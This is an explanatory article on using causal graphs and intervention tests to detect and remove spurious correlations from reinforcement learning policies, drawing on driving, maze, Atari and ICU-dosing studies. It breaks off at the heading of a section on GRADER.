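# Causal graphs for removing spurious correlations from reinforcement learning policies

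## Causal graphs, reinforcement learning and spurious correlations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A policy can do well in training by relying on a feature of the scene that accompanies high reward without causing it, but it will fail once the feature and high reward no longer occur together. An association that does not arise from one variable causing the other is called a spurious correlation. Causal graphs, whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, give researchers a way to work out which associations should hold when conditions change.

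In a driving example from *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a car learns to drive on roads where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Neither daylight nor traffic causes the other. They are correlated because the sun and human activity keep roughly the same hours. A policy that relies on this correlation goes wrong when a special event fills the streets at night, because the car has never encountered a dark, crowded road.

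### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A state is usually a list of state variables. The simulated version of the driving task has 24.

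A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following it produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

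Expected return is an average over the situations encountered in training. Two policies with the same average therefore count as equally good, whether the features they use are causally relevant or only correlated with reward.

### Structural causal models and interventions

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines a structural causal model as consisting of background variables that the model leaves unexplained, variables that it explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, called its parents, and from background variables, which act as noise.

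For the car, let C stand for the sun and human activity together, B for brightness, D for traffic density, A for the action and R for the reward. A much simplified model is then:

- B ← f₁(C, noise)
- D ← f₂(C, noise)
- A ← π(B, D)
- R ← f₃(D, A, noise)

The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable that its function takes as input. Arrows run from C to B and D, from B and D to A, and from D and A to R. No arrow joins B and D, and none runs directly from B to R. These missing arrows express the graph's assumptions. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be nil. For problems that unfold over time, researchers often draw a transition graph, in which arrows run from the state variables and actions at one step to the state variables and reward that follow.

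An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, it deletes the arrows into X. This differs from observing that X equals x. Suppose day and night are equally common, and traffic is always heavy by day and absent at night. Then P(heavy traffic | B = bright) is 1, because it is bright only by day. Floodlights that stay on at all hours would set B to bright at night too. P(heavy traffic | do(B = bright)) is ½, because the floodlights don't affect traffic.

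Two actions can even rank in opposite orders under observation and under intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic in which a patient's rescaled age, U, is uniform between 0 and 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0 a patient recovers if U is below 0.4; under treatment 1, only if U is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is positive. Treatment 0 is therefore better. If Δ is 0.2, the clinic's records show that 25% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do, because all the patients on treatment 0 are old. A learner that relied on these records would choose treatment 1, although assigning treatments regardless of age would give recovery rates of 40% for treatment 0 and 20% for treatment 1.

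The graph alone would not have settled the choice either. If the sign of Δ were reversed, treatment 1 would become the better one, but the graph would stay the same because the same variables would still enter the same functions. One can use a graph to work out which comparisons are trustworthy, but making those comparisons still requires data.

### Common causes, chains and common effects

Whether two variables correlate depends on the paths between them in the graph, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Every path with more than one arrow is made up of one or more of three patterns.

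A common cause, or fork, is the pattern B ← C → D. Brightness (B) and traffic (D) correlate because C affects both, although neither affects the other, and C is called their confounder. Holding C fixed removes the correlation. For example, at noon on ordinary working days, dimming from a passing cloud does not help predict the number of vehicles.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. In an example from Deng and colleagues, eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. The correlation between fruit and scurvy therefore reflects a real effect. Holding the middle variable fixed removes this correlation, because among sailors with the same vitamin C intake, eating fruit no longer predicts who falls ill.

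Conditioning on a common effect (a collider), or on anything downstream of it, instead creates a correlation between its independent causes. Suppose a car brakes for either a red light or a vehicle close ahead, and the two occur independently. Among the moments when the car is braking, they are correlated, because if no vehicle is close ahead, the light is almost certainly red. In the same way, keeping only the episodes that end in a crash creates a correlation in the dataset between every pair of independent causes of crashes.

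The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a fork or chain whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph. If Z leaves a path open, they are dependent given Z in at least one compatible distribution, but not necessarily in all of them.

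In the car's graph, brightness predicts the reward through the open path B ← C → D → R. Once density and the action are fixed, no open path remains, so brightness gives no further information about the immediate reward and a good policy could ignore it. But on the training roads, "slow down when it is bright" and "slow down when the road is crowded" prescribe the same action at every step and earn the same return, so a neural network may learn either rule or a blend of the two. On a dark, crowded road, the rules prescribe different actions, and training has not constrained the network's output there because that combination of inputs never occurred.

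Ding and colleagues measured how much a spurious correlation reduces a policy's reward in the driving simulator Carla. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a nominal environment with many vehicles by day and none in the evening, then tested it in a shifted environment with many vehicles in the evening and none by day. With rewards scaled so that SAC scored 1.00 in the nominal environment, it scored 0.56 in the shifted one. A method designed to break the correlation scored 0.99 in the shifted environment, so that environment was not harder in itself.

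### Where spurious correlations come from

The car's trouble starts with a hidden common cause of two state variables. Ding and colleagues model the general case by letting each variable in the next state depend on the current state, the action and a hidden confounder c, drawn from some distribution. While that distribution stays fixed, the agent experiences an ordinary Markov decision process and sees no failed prediction it could learn from, so more training of the same sort doesn't help. The policy fails only when the distribution of c changes. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a similar case, in which a car that learned in sunny California to accelerate under a blue sky then has to drive in overcast Seattle.

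Spurious correlations also arise when observations contain traces of past actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for several moments, the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the policy mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. A car that brakes only when the light is already on never starts braking. In their analysis, the confounder is the previous state and action, which influence both the current observation and the expert's current action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) instead treats the hazard on the road as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. It notes that the problem is also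 called "latching", because the policy latches on to its own history.

A symptom of this is that more information makes the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues reprint Wang and colleagues' results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The policy with the history was better at predicting held-out expert actions, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, it scored about half as well on distance, 145 against 269, and had nearly twice the collisions, 6.49 against 3.38. Anyone choosing between the policies by testing them on held-out recordings would have picked the wrong one, because the recordings contain the same spurious correlation as the training data.

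The agent's own behavior can also create a spurious correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. For example, an agent that always takes the same route to each goal can infer the right goal from its position and forget the signal that told it where to go. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from work on correlations that the agent does not help create.

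Finally, hidden causes may lie behind the actions in logged data, as age does in the clinic. If u is the hidden cause, the two quantities at stake, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues write them, are:

- E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)
- E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

Only the weights differ, because the records weight each value of u by how often it led someone to choose action a, whereas a new policy will be applied to each value as often as it occurs. If u was recorded, an analyst can restore the right weights by back-door adjustment.

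Reinforcement learning has a partial defence here that copying an expert lacks. The agent sets its own actions, which cuts any arrow from a hidden cause into them, so adopting a policy is an intervention in the sense defined above. But the agent intervenes only on its actions. It observes the brightness of the sky without controlling it, so even unlimited practice on the same roads leaves the correlation between daylight and traffic intact.

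### Distraction and composition correlations

Spurious correlations also differ in which variables they link, which affects the choice of remedy. Ding and colleagues call a correlation a distraction correlation when only one of the variables matters to the task, and a composition correlation when both do. They built four tasks of each kind, half in Carla and half in the robot-arm simulator Robosuite. The last column gives the reward of plain SAC after the correlation changed, again scaled so that its nominal reward is 1.00.

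| Task | What goes together in training | Kind | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Daylight and many vehicles | Distraction | 0.56 |
| CarType | Trucks and low speed, motorcycles and high speed | Distraction | 0.63 |
| Lift | A cube's colour and its side of the table | Distraction | 0.58 |
| Wipe | The shape of a dirty patch and the position of a cube | Distraction | 0.16 |
| Stack | A cube and a plate on the same side of the table | Composition | 0.26 |
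| Door | A nearby door and a low handle | Composition | 0.08 |
| Behavior | The other car's position and aggressive driving | Composition | 0.13 |
| Crossing | A green light and a crossing pedestrian | Composition | 0.81 |

Hiding the irrelevant variable removes a distraction correlation, since a robot that cannot see the cube's colour cannot depend on it. This does not work in Stack, where the robot needs the positions of both the cube and the plate. It has to use both positions without relying on the cube and plate being on the same side.

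Two of the tasks, Crossing and Behavior, fit the idea of a spurious correlation only loosely, because their shifted versions change a real mechanism. In Crossing, the pedestrian crosses because of the traffic light during training but ignores it in the shifted version. In Behavior, the other driver responds differently to the same situation. A policy that fails on these tasks has not necessarily mistaken a correlation for a cause. It may have learned a causal relationship that held only in training, and a correct causal graph of the training environment would have included an arrow for it. Causal methods assume that mechanisms stay the same when conditions change, so a correct graph offers less protection when the mechanisms themselves change.

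### Two meanings of "graph-based representation"

Papers on reinforcement learning use this phrase both for causal graphs and for the graphs inside graph neural networks, and the two are easy to run together. A graph neural network computes a representation for each node by passing messages along edges. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models*, set the two formulas side by side:

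- Graph neural network: hᵢ = φ(dᵢ, ⊕ ψ(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where ⊕ combines the messages from all neighbours j of node i
- Structural causal model: Vᵢ ← fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the data at node i, ψ computes a message from a pair of nodes, and φ turns the combined messages into the new representation hᵢ. Both formulas compute a node's value from the nodes connected to it, but the connections mean different things. An edge in the network passes information between nodes. An engineer might connect every car to all cars within fifty metres, or brightness to traffic density, and judge those edges only by whether they improve predictions. In a causal graph, an arrow from brightness to density would mean that brightness affects density, which is false.

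A graph neural network also applies the same functions φ and ψ at every node, while a structural causal model has a separate mechanism for each variable. The ordinary network has no counterpart to do(X = x), so Zečević and colleagues defined one by making a node under intervention stop receiving messages from its parents. This requires knowing in advance which neighbours are the parents. They proved that for any structural causal model, some choice of φ and ψ reproduces its functions exactly, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find that choice. They expect the search to be difficult because a single shared ψ must stand in for every separate mechanism.

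### Where a graph can enter training

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues list several places where causal knowledge can enter reinforcement learning, including the agent's model of the world, its representation of the state and the mixing of data from different sources. Four places matter most when causal graphs are used to guard against spurious correlations, and the car example illustrates what each would involve.

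- **The inputs.** A mask, a list of zeros and ones over the state variables, removes those with no causal bearing on the task. The car's policy would receive traffic density and not brightness.
- **The transition model.** Some agents learn to predict the next state and plan with the predictions. A graph can limit each prediction to the variable's parents, so that a change in brightness alone never leads the car to expect more traffic.
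- **The data.** Knowing that no arrow joins brightness and density, a designer can add examples of dark, crowded roads and bright, empty ones. With logged data, the graph shows which hidden causes an analyst must correct for.
- **The reward.** Where the reward is itself a learned function, it can pick up spurious correlations of its own, and an agent that maximises it will then pursue them. A graph can restrict the function to the variables that ought to determine the reward: for the car, how it drove in the traffic around it, whatever the light.

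## Testing whether a trained policy relies on a spurious correlation

Before restricting a policy's inputs or changing its training data, a developer needs to know whether the policy depends on a spurious correlation. A brightness rule and a traffic rule produce the same driving on the car's training roads, so the developer has to break the correlation between brightness and traffic to see which rule the car follows.

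### The intervention test

1. Name a suspect variable, and list the variables that ought to determine the action. For the car, the suspect is brightness and the proper cause is traffic density.
2. Set the suspect to a new value and hold the proper causes fixed. The car meets the same crowded road by day and then in the dark. For a dashboard light that comes on with braking, the tester would switch the light and leave the road alone.
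3. Compare the policy's actions in the two versions.
4. Run whole episodes in the nominal and shifted environments and compare the returns.

If changing only the suspect variable changes the policy's actions, the policy uses that variable. This use is harmful if the return also falls. For example, a driving policy might brake slightly more in bright light without any drop in return.

The test depends on the causal graph being right. On a real road, darkness shortens the distance a driver can see, so slowing down at night may be sensible. The car's response to brightness is spurious only if brightness has no effect of its own on the reward.

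In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) tested whether two agents relied on the floor type to find a reward pill at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where a sand floor went with a pill on the left and a grass floor with a pill on the right. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Observation alone did not distinguish the agents, since each went left with an estimated probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then placed the pill independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, B still went left with probability 0.996, but A's probability fell to 0.536.

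The adjustment formula explains why A's figure is near one half:

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(goes left | floor f, pill left) · P(floor f)

Agent A follows the floor, so the first factor is close to 1 for one floor type and close to 0 for the other. The two floor types are equally common. When the researchers set the floor instead, A's choice depended almost entirely on the floor type, while B's stayed at about 50%.

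Moving the pill exposed the fault without anyone having to suspect the floor. Déletang and colleagues point out that working out what an agent relies on instead can be much harder. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same logic to language models. It adds to a maths question a cue that accompanied search questions in training, then checks whether the model searches the web.

### What else could lower the return

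A policy's reward may fall in a shifted environment simply because that environment is harder. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) addressed this by training new agents under the changed conditions. They used Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. In one example, filling in a single segment before the start cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level.

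Agents trained on the changed versions scored 94% of the baseline with an extra segment, 90% with a random starting position, 77% with some segments already filled and 74% with one enemy moved along its path. If the original agent scores much lower than these agents, difficulty can't fully explain the gap. The control failed for the version with enemies removed, where the agent trained on it reached only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that training run may have gone badly. A low score from the original agent on that version would therefore be little evidence that it relies on a spurious correlation.

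Another control is to change the task in a way that makes it easier for people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games and tested about 130 people on 15 of them. People's scores rose on 13 games and fell on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that played from raw pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

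In the game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so the height of the paddle predicts the height of the ball. Agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and their scores drop when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network, highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, so they don't reveal this reliance. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) recommends using such maps to form hypotheses that researchers can then test with interventions.

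Even an easier game can look unfamiliar, and a network may perform badly on unfamiliar images without relying on any particular shortcut. The maze experiment largely avoids this problem because agent A had seen both floors and both pill positions, and only the combinations were new. When a test can't be built from familiar parts, a tester can change something equally conspicuous that never correlated with reward. If the score falls just as far, reliance on the suspect variable probably didn't cause the original drop.

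### Why good scores do not settle the matter

Training reward and validation error can both look good as long as the correlation holds. In the Grand Theft Auto example, the policy with the lower validation error drove worse.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, found this pattern in two policies that learned from hospital records to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). MedDT imitates clinicians and receives their earlier doses as input. HCT-RL doesn't receive earlier doses and has a different training objective. MedDT had a much lower error on held-out patients (0.0098 versus 0.0742) and a slightly higher estimated return.

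The researchers then set each patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises in shock, to 15 levels in turn and left the other variables as recorded. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. HCT-RL raised its average treatment by about 10% over the range, whereas MedDT cut treatment by about 15% before partly recovering at the extreme values. Ren and Liao suggest that very high lactate often coincides with a move to comfort care, when clinicians withdraw drugs. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it directly because the records don't label that move. The lactate result also comes from one training run of each policy, and the policies differ in too many ways to attribute it to any single difference. It still shows that the more accurate imitator can be the one that responds in the wrong direction.

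### Policy confounding

Both hospital policies learned from other people's decisions. An agent that learns from its own interaction chooses its own actions, but its policy also determines which states it visits. As it settles on one way of doing the task, it visits a narrower range of states, and variables that were independent during early exploration become correlated.

Suau and colleagues illustrate policy confounding with a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location and can remember the signal, which it sees only once.

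While the agent moves at random, it needs both its location and the signal to predict the reward. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. It can then infer the signal from its location, so it can forget the signal and still predict the reward. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. If the agent has stopped using the signal, it heads for the wrong goal after sliding. It fails even though the ice only moves it onto paths it could have taken in the original maze, and the goals and rewards haven't changed.

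The policy adds an arrow to the causal graph from the signal to the first action, so the signal affects every later location. The signal also determines which goal gives the reward, so it is a common cause of location and reward. If the agent acts at random, the arrow from signal to action disappears, and location no longer predicts which goal gives the reward.

For the formal definition, let Φ(s) be a representation that keeps only some of the variables in state s. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

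R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the corresponding inequality holds for the transition probabilities. The left side considers only the states that π visits. The right side considers every state with the same values of the kept variables, visited or not. If Φ keeps only location, the reward at the green goal is +1 on the left, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. On the right it may be +1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that if following a policy makes a variable dispensable that the environment as a whole requires, the reduced representation is confounded. An agent can also pick up a useless variable this way. With a fixed start and a fixed sequence of moves, a step counter can stand in for location.

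Their experiments used this maze and two other small grid worlds. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from episodes its current policy has just produced, with a deep Q-network (DQN), which also learns from a buffer of older experience. PPO's return in the altered environments rose at first, then fell as its policy settled on a route. DQN performed optimally in both versions. When the researchers cut its buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, its return in the altered maze also declined, because recent, similar episodes filled the buffer.

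More varied experience often helped. With 10% random actions, DQN avoided the problem in the maze even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but random noise was not enough in a corridor task called Key2Door. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the reachable states makes a policy less likely to exploit correlations found only in training. The problem also affects learned models of the environment. *Deep SPI* (2025) explains that their predictions can become unreliable when a new policy differs greatly from the one that collected the data.

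To confirm the cause, Suau and colleagues swapped the colour of the signal in the agent's remembered observations, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect at the far end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. The agent had learned to use the colour correctly and then stopped, so a test partway through training could have passed a policy that later failed. The researchers designed these environments to expose the effect and did not establish how common it is in realistic tasks.

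### How the advantage function reduces the effect

Policy gradient methods such as PPO make each action the agent has tried more or less likely in proportion to a weight. The weight can be the action value, Q(s, a), or the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. Researchers usually choose the advantage because it makes updates less noisy. *Breaking Habits*, Suau's 2025 follow-up, shows that using the advantage also counteracts policy confounding.

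Suppose the network computes V from a representation Φ that has dropped a variable. V is then an average over all the state-action pairs that look alike under Φ. Let p be the share of one pair among them, and let Q̃ be the average value of the others. Then V(Φ(s)) = p·Q(s, a) + (1 − p)·Q̃, and therefore

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)) = (1 − p) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

A pair that the agent meets nearly every time gets a weight close to zero. A rare pair keeps almost the full difference.

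In the 2025 version of Key2Door, the agent fetches a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it holds the key. The agent almost always has the key when it is next to the door, so it can learn to move right at that location regardless of whether it has the key. The table gives the weights at that location for a representation that keeps only location.

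| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of holding the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The corresponding Q-values are 1 and 0 in every row. Weighting updates by these values reinforces moving right after each success but never penalizes moving right without the key. If the weights are advantages instead, the habitual success hardly changes the policy, while the rare mistake changes it a lot.

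In all three grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. This held for PPO and for a simpler method, REINFORCE. Subtracting V from the Q-values leaves the average update unchanged, so the benefit comes from correcting the imbalance within limited batches of experience. Consistent with this, larger batches helped the Q-value agents in two of the three environments.

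Standard PPO uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau hypothesizes that it failed because most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect. Consistent with this, PPO with this rescaling failed the altered version of Key2Door.

The formula assumes that the estimate of Q reflects the full state, which it does when it comes at least partly from observed returns. If a network estimates Q from the same reduced representation, the result no longer holds in this form. The evidence comes only from the three environments built to show the problem, and Suau does not claim that the learned representation is guaranteed to be causal. The mechanism is also a little uncertain, because the advantage-trained agent in the maze kept using a variety of routes, which could itself have preserved its use of the signal. Finally, a large weight on a rare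 event has no effect if the event never occurs, so the advantage function does not help a car that never meets a dark, crowded road.

### ReCCoVER: searching for fragile states

A plain intervention test requires someone to decide what to change. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, automate part of that decision and look for a safer set of features. Their method has five steps:

1. Find critical states, meaning those whose value is higher than that of every state the agent can reach in one step. These tend to come just before a large reward.
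2. Train a second network that can act on different subsets of the features. In each training episode it receives a randomly chosen mask and sees only the features the mask allows.
3. From each critical state, create alternative environments by setting one feature to another value. Keep those that lead to states the original policy has rarely or never visited.
4. Run the original policy and each feature-subset policy for a few steps in every alternative. Flag the state if the original does badly and a subset policy does much better.
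5. Inspect the flagged cases by hand, work out where the original features mislead the policy, and propose the better subset for that region.

Step 4 controls for task difficulty. If the intervention has made the task impossible, every subset policy should fail too, and the method does not flag the trained policy.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested their method on policies they had deliberately trained to rely on spurious correlations. In a taxi game, they scrambled the destination during training so that the policy relied on a description of the passenger, which normally predicted the destination. Of the 16 critical states it found, the method flagged four, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. In a traffic game, the policy copied the car ahead and ignored the traffic light. The method flagged one of two critical states, the one in which the light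 was red and the car ahead drove on. After they retrained both policies with the proposed features, the method flagged no states.

The traffic game also shows why one fixed mask may not be enough. The agent needs to watch the car ahead to avoid hitting it, but at a red light it should ignore that car's movement.

These tests show that the method can find a planted fault, but not how well it finds faults that arise on their own. The researchers also limited the search to four feature subsets in the taxi game and three in the traffic game. In the traffic game, they retrained the policy in an environment where the car ahead sometimes ran red lights. That change to the training data could have broken the correlation even without feature selection.

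A plain test requires no further training, only the finished policy, a simulator that can set the suspect variable, and enough episodes to estimate the effect of changing it. ReCCoVER also needs a value function, a second trained network and a person to interpret the flags. With N features of M values each, there are up to N × M alternative environments per critical state and 2^N feature subsets, which is nearly 17 million subsets for the 24 variables of the simulated driving task. The plain test is the better first step when there is an obvious suspect. ReCCoVER's extra work makes more sense when there is no obvious suspect and the features are few.

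### How the test can mislead

- **Impossible interventions.** A patient with very high lactate and otherwise healthy readings may not exist, so a strange dose for that patient may not matter. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their lactate test assumes biomarkers can move independently. In a separate test they changed blood pressure, heart rate and lactate together.
- **Several features changed at once.** If the shifted road is darker, wetter and busier, a lower return doesn't identify the cause. Witty and colleagues recommend changing one component at a time for this reason.
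- **Too few shifted conditions.** Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. When they moved the reward, its success rate was 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. A tester who tried only the west would have badly underestimated the problem.

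## Learning a causal graph and planning with it

Whether a policy's response to brightness is spurious depends on the causal graph, which is initially unknown for most tasks. A developer can draw one from expert knowledge or infer it from data, and an agent can then plan with a transition model that follows the graph.

### Choosing the variables

A causal graph can only relate the variables it includes. If the car's variables leave out traffic density, the graph cannot show that density affects the reward and daylight does not. Redundant variables also cause problems. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a state that includes both the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of its hand. The angles determine the position at the same instant, which violates their method's assumption that every cause acts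 one step before its effect.

That assumption also makes the graph easier to identify. Data without a time order often fit several graphs equally well, since an arrow in either direction would explain why two variables correlate. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) describes this equivalence as the usual limit on what observation can establish. In a transition graph, every arrow runs from one step to the next, so we only have to determine which arrows exist.

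### Three ways to obtain a graph

**Expert knowledge** needs no data, but the expert has to be right about every missing arrow. Researchers who design their own test environments can write down the true graph. For a hospital ward or a public road, experts usually know only part of the graph. They may know, for example, that the weather affects the wipers and not the reverse. They can still rule out some arrows and learn the rest from data.

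**Conditional independence tests** check whether two variables still correlate once others are held fixed. If they don't, the analyst deletes the arrow between them. Going from independence in the data to a missing arrow in the graph takes three assumptions:

- The causal Markov condition: variables that the graph separates, in the sense of d-separation, are independent in the data.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. A driver who presses the accelerator just hard enough to hold a steady speed on every hill violates this, because speed then looks independent of slope.
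- Causal sufficiency: the list includes every common cause of the variables on it.

**A trainable adjacency matrix** holds one number for each possible arrow. In *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these numbers set the probability of each arrow, and a separate function predicts each variable from its parents in a graph sampled from those probabilities. Methods of this kind usually add a sparsity penalty, so that an arrow remains only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A hidden common cause can produce false arrows with this approach too, because it makes one variable useful for predicting another that it doesn't cause.

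The penalty is also hard to set. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that a large one sacrifices accuracy on rare events, while a small one leaves in spurious correlations that come from frequent events. (De Haan and colleagues avoided both tests and penalties by searching over masks according to the return that each one earned.)

### A test worked by hand

Suppose a door opens only if the agent holds a key, K, and a nearby lamp, L, matches K in 90% of the data. Out of 1,000 attempts at the door, the agent held the key in half:

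| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Key held | 450 attempts, all open | 50 attempts, all open |
| No key | 50 attempts, none open | 450 attempts, none open |

The lamp predicts opening well. The door opened in 450 of the 500 attempts with the lamp on and in 50 of the 500 with it off. But whether the lamp was on or off, the door always opened when the agent had the key and never when it didn't. The lamp makes no difference once the key is held fixed, so the analyst deletes the arrow from lamp to door. The analyst then holds the lamp fixed to test the key, and keeps the arrow from key to door because, with the lamp on, the door still opened every time the agent had the key and never when it didn't.

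Only the 100 attempts in which the key and lamp disagree help distinguish their effects. If the lamp matched the key 99% of the time, there would be only 10 such attempts. Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps predict another once the rest are known. For the key and door, given the lamp, it is 0.47 bits when the lamp matches the key 90% of the time and 0.08 bits when they match 99% of the time. A method that keeps only arrows whose conditional mutual information exceeds a fixed threshold can therefore drop a real cause as the spurious correlation gets stronger.

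If L always equals K, the measure is zero for both variables because each adds no information once the other is known. Testing every arrow this way would therefore delete both, and a trainable matrix could keep either one. No test on these data can distinguish the two variables, however many attempts the data include. The agent has to intervene, for example by switching the lamp off and trying the door with the key in hand.

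The example also shows why unmeasured common causes matter. Suppose holding the key lights the lamp, but nobody recorded the key. Whichever other variables the analyst held fixed, the lamp would still predict opening, so the false arrow from the lamp to opening would stay in the graph.

### Rewarding interventions that expose errors

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) trained an agent to look for situations that expose errors in a learned causal graph. The agent must eat food to survive in a grid world, and can collect keys to open chests. In two of the three layouts it usually has a key by the time it eats, so the learned graph contains a false arrow from keys to health. To correct the graph, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

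The procedure is a loop:

1. Collect episodes with a random policy.
2. Predict each variable from the previous values of all variables, using linear regression with a sparsity penalty. Large weights become arrows.
3. Design a reward for behavior that is likely to contradict this graph.
4. Train an agent on that reward, add its episodes to the data, and fit the graph again.

The researchers compared three rewards for step 3. The Edge method picks an arrow with a positive weight from fᵢ to fⱼ and gives the agent a reward of fᵢ − fⱼ. For a supposed arrow from lamp to door, the reward would be highest when the lamp is on and the door is shut. The Node method rewards the agent for setting one variable to a target value while keeping everything else much the same. The Loss method uses the graph's prediction error as the reward.

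Behind all three is a definition of the right graph as the one with the smallest loss under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the prediction error of graph G on data from policy π. A graph that uses the key to predict health has low error on ordinary episodes but high error on episodes where the agent eats without a key, so it does not meet the definition.

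Volodin and colleagues prove that random actions can replace deliberate interventions if data is unlimited, the learner always finds the best fit, and the true graph predicts perfectly under every policy. The last condition fails when there is noise. When they made food sometimes appear in empty cells, "food is present and the agent has a key" predicted health better than food alone on typical data. Random actions can also be very slow to reach informative states. If such a state lies at the end of n correct moves, with two options at each, the chance of reaching it at random is proportional to 1/2ⁿ.

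When items were placed at random, both a random policy and one trained on the ordinary reward found the true graph. In the other two layouts, these policies almost never found it, and the intervention methods succeeded more often. The Loss method did best on the smaller layout because the other two methods first have to pick the right arrow or variable to test. The evidence is modest, since the smaller layout had 10 runs per setting and the researchers designed the variables by hand. They also measured only whether the agent found the graph, not whether it then acted better.

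Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction error kept repeating highly random transitions, because noise always produces some error. They instead rewarded the agent for how much better a predictor using all variables did than one using only the parents in the current graph. A missing arrow widens this gap because, unlike noise, it makes only the second predictor worse. In a robot task, the graph learned with this reward classified 90.2% of possible arrows correctly, compared with 88.9% for the prediction-error reward and 89.1% for skills chosen at random.

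### GRADER: discovery and planning in one loop

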